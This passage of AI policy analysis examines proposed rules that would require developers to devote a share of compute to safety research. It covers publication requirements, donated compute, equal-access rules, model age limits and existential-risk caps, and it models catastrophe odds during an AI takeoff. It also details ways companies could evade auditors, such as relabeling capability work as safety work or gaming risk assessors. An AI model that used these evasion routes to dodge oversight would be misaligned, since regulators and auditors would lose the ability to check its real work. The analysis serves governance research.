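The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgments by having auditors check whether the developer had published a project, which is easier than deciding whether it is safety research.

By default, the developer would publish the code and results of everything it ran on the counted compute. It could withhold some kinds of code that the regulator had exempted in advance, such as code that would reveal the architecture of its models. A safety researcher who needed to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would have full records of what ran on the chips and would be instructed to make sure that any progress on capability was published.

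Regulators would raise the minimum from about 5 percent to perhaps 25 percent only once the rules seemed to produce progress on safety without too much progress on capability. If customers get 70 percent of compute throughout, 30 percent is left for all research. With a 5 percent safety minimum, a company can openly use up to 25 percent of its compute for capability research and could mislabel only another 5 percent as safety work. With a 25 percent minimum, it can openly use only 5 percent for capability research but could mislabel up to 25 percent, so the regulator depends heavily on the rules working.

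Publication lowers the recovery rate because part of the value of a capability finding lies in rivals not having it. Let $a$ be that part, and let $\rho$ be the fraction of the advantage that the developer keeps despite publication, through redactions, delays or know-how that never gets into a paper. For work that would otherwise have a recovery rate of 1, the new rate is

$$\delta = 1 - a(1 - \rho).$$

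In the calibration of Gan's paper on competing labs, about 91 percent of what a racing lab gains by finishing a month sooner comes from better odds of winning the commercial prize. If capability findings had the same split, full publication would cut the recovery rate to about 0.09, low enough to make relabeling pointless. But the 91 percent figure comes from Gan's fitted scenario and has not been measured.

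For some relabeled work, $a$ is close to zero. A project that stops a company's agent from deleting files in the company's product keeps nearly all its value to the company after publication, because rivals have different products. The rule is therefore least effective for product reliability work, which is also the easiest to relabel. It works best for general training methods, which any rival could use.

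But publication may push companies toward less relevant research, and the AI Futures Project is unsure how much secrecy to allow. The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. It assumes a floor of 25 units, a developer that would do 5 units of safety research without a floor, and an $a$ of 0.8. Relevance is the value of a unit of publishable research compared with a unit of research that uses the company's real systems.

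| Advantage kept through redactions | Recovery rate | Real safety compute | Relevance | Compute times relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 25 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 17.9 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 11.3 |
| All (no publication) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

With these numbers, allowing a few redactions is better than allowing none, and all three versions of the rule are better than secrecy. But if relevance under full publication were 0.15 instead of 0.4, the strictest version would do worse than no publication rule. That is one reason to test the rule at 5 percent first.

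In Gan's model, if every lab published all its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The AI Futures Project's rule covers only the counted share, so most capability research would stay private. Gan also warns that a lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and that foreign rivals can read whatever domestic ones can.

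Publication does less to prevent the use of weak agents or the choice of dull projects. Outside researchers could at least read the results and complain, and their complaints would be more useful if each paper had to name the model that did the work. But if a developer published several hundred automated studies a year, its critics would have too much to read, just as the auditors do.

### Other rules and the ways around them

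A developer could instead donate the compute, which the AI Futures Project allows if it goes to outside safety nonprofits. The recovery rate for donated compute should be close to zero, since people with no stake in the product would choose the projects. The developer could still pick friendly recipients, offer old chips or off-peak hours, and keep its strongest models to itself. A quarter of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 is also about $2.2 billion, and outside research groups might lack both the staff and the access to spend that much well.

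The group describes another option as competitive with publication. Auditors would confirm that the counted compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company's best models would gain from any capability insights the research produced. The regulator would adjust the floor to match. The research could then stay private and use the company's real systems. A developer could game the estimate by keeping a useful finding out of its models until the audit was over, or by describing the finding as narrower than it was. The estimate is also the kind of forecast that Scher says the field can't yet make well.

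Neither option requires a developer to give its own safety teams good agents. An equal-access rule would do so by entitling safety teams to any model that capability researchers use, on the same day and with the same reasoning budget and priority in the queue. The AI Futures Project's proposals include no such rule. Compliance would be fairly easy to check from usage records, but a developer could comply while giving capability researchers a specially trained version of the shared model that didn't count as a new one. The rule would also need an exception for security restrictions like those OpenAI placed on Astra. That exception would be harder to abuse if it had an end date and required an auditor's signature.

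Setting a minimum age for models used in research would narrow the gap between safety and capability researchers by restricting which models capability researchers can use. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research and development. If time horizons double every four months, such a model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest one can. If the rule applied to everyone, it would remove most of the advantage a developer could give its capability researchers. A developer could get around it by equipping an old model with better tools, or by arguing that the new model's work didn't count as research.

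The group would ideally exempt safety research from the age limit so that it could use the newest models. That would help honest safety teams, but it would also give the newest agents to capability projects disguised as safety work, while openly labeled capability work was limited to old ones. A disguised project's recovery rate could then exceed 1, and the developer would want to relabel everything it could. Because of this risk, the group would drop the exemption if it proved too easy to game, or allow AI-assisted safety research only within the published share.

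Risk limits try to measure the risk that safety work is meant to reduce, rather than the share of resources spent on safety. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate a company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming months, and the government would cap a weighted average of their estimates. The group's illustrative cap is about 1 percent a month. Three companies at that cap would reach a combined risk of 40 percent after about 17 months, so the limit is very permissive by the standards of any other industry.

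Under a risk limit, a developer would gain nothing from a pointless project or an outdated agent, because neither would lower its assessed risk. But it would have a strong reason to influence the assessors, by withholding bad news or fixing whatever they looked at. The AI Futures Project also worries that the limit would reward quick reductions in present danger over research that would take years to help, and that a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to test the assessors against, so two of them could honestly disagree about a risk by a factor of ten.

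### A safety share with and without a limit on capability research

All these checks aim to ensure that the share counted as safety work really is safety work. Gan's model of three competing labs gives an idea of how much a real share would achieve in one scenario. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the middle column, each lab chooses its own level of capability research. In the last, a common rule holds all three labs to the single level that maximizes their joint payoff.

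| Safety share, honestly carried out | Labs choose their own capability research | Common rule limits capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Without a common rule, catastrophe remains more likely than not even with a fivefold increase in honest safety work, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. The labs also race faster if audits improve the quality of the work. If each month of safety research produces a quarter more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but it falls only to 66 percent because the labs speed up.

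These results depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 75 percent starting risk and the 18-month takeoff are judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan assumed or fitted the rest, including the size of the prize. When he starts from a 25 percent risk instead, a common rule with a 5 percent safety share lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the rule still reduces risk, but the gap is much smaller.

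The common rule behind the lowest figures is also extreme. With a 5 percent safety share, it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute and stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. If the rule may delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the lowest figure it can reach is 47 percent, which is lower than the 53.6 percent from a large safety share alone but far above 4.1 percent.

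The same table shows the effect of hidden defection. If weak agents and dull projects canceled the whole benefit of moving from a 5 to a 25 percent share, the labs would return to the top row. Without a common rule, the probability would rise from 53.6 back to 75 percent. With one, it would rise only from 4.1 to 5.8 percent, because most of the reduction comes from the limit on capability research.

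Relabeling, by contrast, breaks the limit itself. Suppose all three labs report a 10 percent safety share under the common rule, but half of it is really capability research. Their true safety share is then 5 percent, and their true capability research is about 5 percent of compute instead of well under 1 percent. In that case, Gan's model gives a 40 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 5 percent if the labels were accurate. Auditors of an agreement that also limited capability research would therefore do better to spend most of their time checking whether the projects counted as safety research really were safety research, even if that left little time to judge their quality.
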